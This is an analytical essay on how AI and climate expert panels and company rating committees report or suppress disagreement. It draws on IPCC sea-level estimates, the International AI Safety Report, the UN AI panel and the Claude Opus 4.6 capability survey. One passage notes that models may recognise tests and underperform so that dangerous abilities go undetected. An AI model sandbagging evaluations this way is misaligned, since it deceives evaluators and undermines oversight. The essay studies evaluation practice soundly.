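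A published range's confidence level can hide as much as an omission does. The IPCC defines a "likely" range as one with at least a 66% chance of containing the truth, so up to 17% of the probability can lie above it. If the estimates for 5 °C follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long upper tail, a central 66% range would end at about 105 cm, more than 70 cm below the 95th percentile. Willy Aspinall, one of the researchers, told the University of Bristol that considering only the "likely" range, as the IPCC's previous full report had done, would probably lead to a poor evaluation of the risks.

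Allowing for links between ice-sheet processes, including the chance that several go badly at once, also raised the specialists' estimates by roughly 15%. A drafting committee can easily miss this effect if separate teams write the chapters on each process and the summary just adds up their ranges.

### How the International AI Safety Report reaches its wording

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for advanced AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote it with a team of more than 30 people. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. The writers then sent a full draft to senior advisers, companies, civil society groups and an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. They considered the comments and used them "where appropriate". Yoshua Bengio chaired the report and had ultimate responsibility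 for it.

Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair and secretariat were to seek consensus among the panel members, and the chair would decide if they failed. Members would then see a near-final version and could ask for their differing views to appear in footnotes or an appendix. These rules covered only the first report and its interim version, and were due for review before later ones. The web page for the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024), updated in July 2025, still states that dissenting views can be noted.

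This arrangement weakens the pressure to cut every disputed claim, because no single member can block a sentence. It also gives one person great influence over the balance of the text. Government nominees have the right to a footnote, but the writers and senior advisers, who include some of the best-known researchers in the field, do not. Footnotes also work better for disputing a sentence in the report than for objecting that the draft has left out an important possibility.

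Neither the rules nor the 2026 report's account of its own process includes a step at which anyone records a private estimate. Without published estimates from before deliberation, outsiders can't tell whether the discussions narrowed or widened the contributors' views. Some differences remained. In the 2025 edition, the experts wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" (quoted in Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*).

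The wording of the 2026 report shows both effects of agreement. For AI progress up to 2030, Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to rapid acceleration, and write that there is little expert consensus on which is most likely. This is an honest description, but the range excludes almost no one's view and gives no probabilities. Other statements have no range at all. The summary states without qualification that current systems lack the capabilities to cause scenarios in which AI escapes human control. Readers cannot tell whether all of the hundred or so contributors would have put the chance of current systems causing such scenarios near zero or whether some had doubts.

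The report preserves disagreement best where it cites figures from other sources. One is a pilot study on the chance that AI development would soon fit six years of progress into two. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. Printing both figures is much more useful than averaging them to 14%, though an average would have suited a consensus text. The medians do not show how much people within each group disagreed.

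Some of the borrowed forecasts have already turned out too cautious. Experts had given a 50% chance that AI would score 75% by 2030 on undergraduate-level problems from FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions. By spring 2026 the best score on the main FrontierMath set was 88%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The two documents describe the problems slightly differently, but exceeding a 2030 median within months of publication is a large miss. The report gives only the median, so readers cannot check whether the result lay inside the range the forecasters thought plausible.

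### The United Nations panel

The United Nations General Assembly set up its own 40-member scientific panel on AI in 2025 and asked it to document both consensus and disagreement. The panel's preliminary report, released in July 2026, represents a "broad consensus", and its disclaimer states that nobody is expected to endorse every point. The panel doesn't say how broad the consensus had to be or name any point that a member rejected.

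Tucker, Dignum and colleagues objected to this within days in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They argue that a body of forty experts from many disciplines and regions should expect disagreement, and that the report smooths it over. They want the panel to state its threshold for consensus, publish records of its deliberations and explain how it treats minority positions. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so the objection does not come from an opponent of the idea.

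The criticism fits the report's treatment of catastrophic risk better than its treatment of the economy. On the economy, the panel gives forecasts ranging from less than 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. It also cites a large survey in which most of the disagreement between experts remained even when they assumed the same pace of AI progress, which suggests that faster or slower progress would not settle the argument about the economic effects. On catastrophic risk, the panel says only that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Both sides of the 2023 adversarial collaboration could agree with that statement, even though their estimates were 0.12% and 20%.

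Even the economic range combines figures that measure different things. The lowest estimate is a total over ten years. The survey's median of 1.2% is a yearly rate, which would come to nearly 13% over a decade, and a footnote describes it as total productivity growth, not only AI's share. Panels can create apparent disagreement by reporting such figures as one range, just as they can hide real disagreement.

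The panel's mandate also narrows the report by excluding military uses of AI, and the panel leaves out the misuse of chemical and biological technologies where it concerns the military. The International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026, dropping bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Both bodies announced these limits, but someone who reads only the summary could still take a risk's absence as a sign that experts don't worry about it.

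Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reports would be. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, at least two other people (Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf) contributed to both, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report. Agreement among experts who have all read the same study is weaker evidence for the same reason.

### From red-team scores to a finding

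A red team attacks a system, or plays the part of an attacker, to find its weaknesses. In a 2024 RAND study of biological attacks, some teams planned an attack with the help of a language model and others had only the internet. Specialists scored how workable each plan was, and the two groups' scores showed no statistically significant difference.

Later studies of uplift found different results. In early 2024 OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students on tasks related to making a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a trial in which people using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people without it on plans for acquiring a biological weapon. The models had improved by then and the tasks were different,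 so these results don't contradict one another, but they show that a reassuring finding can quickly become outdated.

Reporting only "no significant difference" also leaves out the range of effects consistent with the data. Suppose six teams have a model and six do not, and the plans' scores on a nine-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups would extend almost two points either side of the estimate. If the measured difference were zero, the data would still be compatible with the model raising the average plan from a 3 to nearly a 5. A government that reads only "no significant difference" may conclude that the model gives no help, even though the data cannot rule out quite a lot of help.

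If two judges confer before scoring a plan and one defers to the other, the record shows perfect agreement, but the score is no more accurate than one judge's alone. Researchers can avoid this by having the judges score separately first and publishing those scores along with the agreed one.

All the judges can also be wrong together. The UN panel and Bengio and colleagues both warn that models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them, so dangerous abilities may go undetected. If a model performs below its real ability during a test, every member of the rating committee sees the same misleading result, and their agreement is then very weak evidence about the model.

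### One level for many opinions

Companies that develop advanced AI use such evidence to rate their models. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had two levels, High and Critical. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025.

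The argument for a single level is that it leads to action. A committee that reports "between 5% and 80%" leaves managers free to pick the end they prefer, whereas a rating commits the company to steps it chose before it knew the result. A rating can also be deliberately cautious, since a company can act on a risk without believing that the harm is probable. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

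Simple arithmetic supports that caution. Let *C* be the cost of unnecessary safeguards and *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model without them. If the chance that the model is dangerous is *p*, safeguards are worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If the loss is nine times the cost, the threshold is 10%. Suppose five assessors put the chance that the model is dangerous at 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. Only one of them thinks it is more likely than not to be dangerous, so a majority vote would give it the lower rating. Their average is 30%, which is above the threshold, so the cost rule would give it the higher rating. A reader who sees only the rating cannot tell which rule the committee used.

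The rating also reflects changes in opinion poorly. If new tests moved all five assessors above 90%, the published level would stay the same, even though they would consider the danger three times as likely as before. Yet a shift of a point or two near the threshold would change the level. Outsiders who follow only the levels will therefore see long periods of apparent stability and sudden jumps.

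Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February 2026, offers a rare view of opinions before and after a committee settled them. The company's automated tests had become too easy to show whether the model could do the work of a junior researcher, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. Five first gave answers suggesting that the model could already do this or could with about three months of extra tooling. Some of the five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, so the company contacted all five. It reported that each had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, which left 0 of 16 saying the model could do the work.

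The explanation may be entirely right, since an expert in the SaferAI pilot also seems to have misread a question at first. But the card describes follow-up questions only to the people whose answers pointed towards the higher rating. If any of the other eleven had made the opposite mistake, nobody would have found out. Correcting errors on only one side shifts the result towards the other, even if every correction is justified. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the first answers, because outsiders could not have noticed the problem without them. It also warned that assessments like this would become more ambiguous.

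Committees inside a company have an interest in the lower rating because a higher one can delay a release. The UN panel points out that developers define these thresholds themselves, with no standard tests or outside verification, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share. Using an outside evaluator would remove the conflict of interest, but the evaluator would still have to reduce several opinions to a one-word rating.

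### Keeping the disagreement on record

Collecting private estimates would be the easiest improvement. Each member could give a probability or an interval for a short list of questions before a drafting meeting and again afterwards. A committee could do this in an hour, and the 272-expert Delphi study shows that specialists will spread their estimates over several levels of harm when asked. The estimates could be anonymous, which would matter to members whose employers or governments have a position on the question. Rating committees could do the same and publish how many assessors favoured each level, along with the rule used to choose the final level.

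Minority statements serve a different purpose, because they give reasons. They are harder to obtain, since a dissenter has to disagree publicly with colleagues in writing, usually at the end of a long process when everybody wants to finish. A panel may therefore have disagreed a good deal even if its report has no dissenting notes. It also matters who can dissent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would let an advisory council add dissenting footnotes, and change the wording by a two-thirds vote, partly to encourage political support. If government representatives use such rights, readers will need to know whether an objection is scientific or diplomatic.

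A body can also publish a distribution separately from its agreed text, as the sea-level specialists did. The text can then keep to what almost everyone accepts, while the distribution shows how much lies outside it. This would suit questions such as the chance of an AI-enabled catastrophe, where a panel can hardly agree on more than "may".

The scientists in *Discerning Experts* feared that officials would treat published disagreement as a reason to do nothing. Companies could also quote the most reassuring expert in a published distribution. Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in 2007 that the IPCC had earned enough credibility to show its uncertainty. The AI bodies are much younger and cannot rely on such credibility. But their readers know that experts disagree publicly about AI, so a text that appears to settle the matter is more likely to reduce trust than one that shows where the members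 stand. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has an early opportunity to show its members' positions in its next annual report, planned for an international meeting in May 2027.
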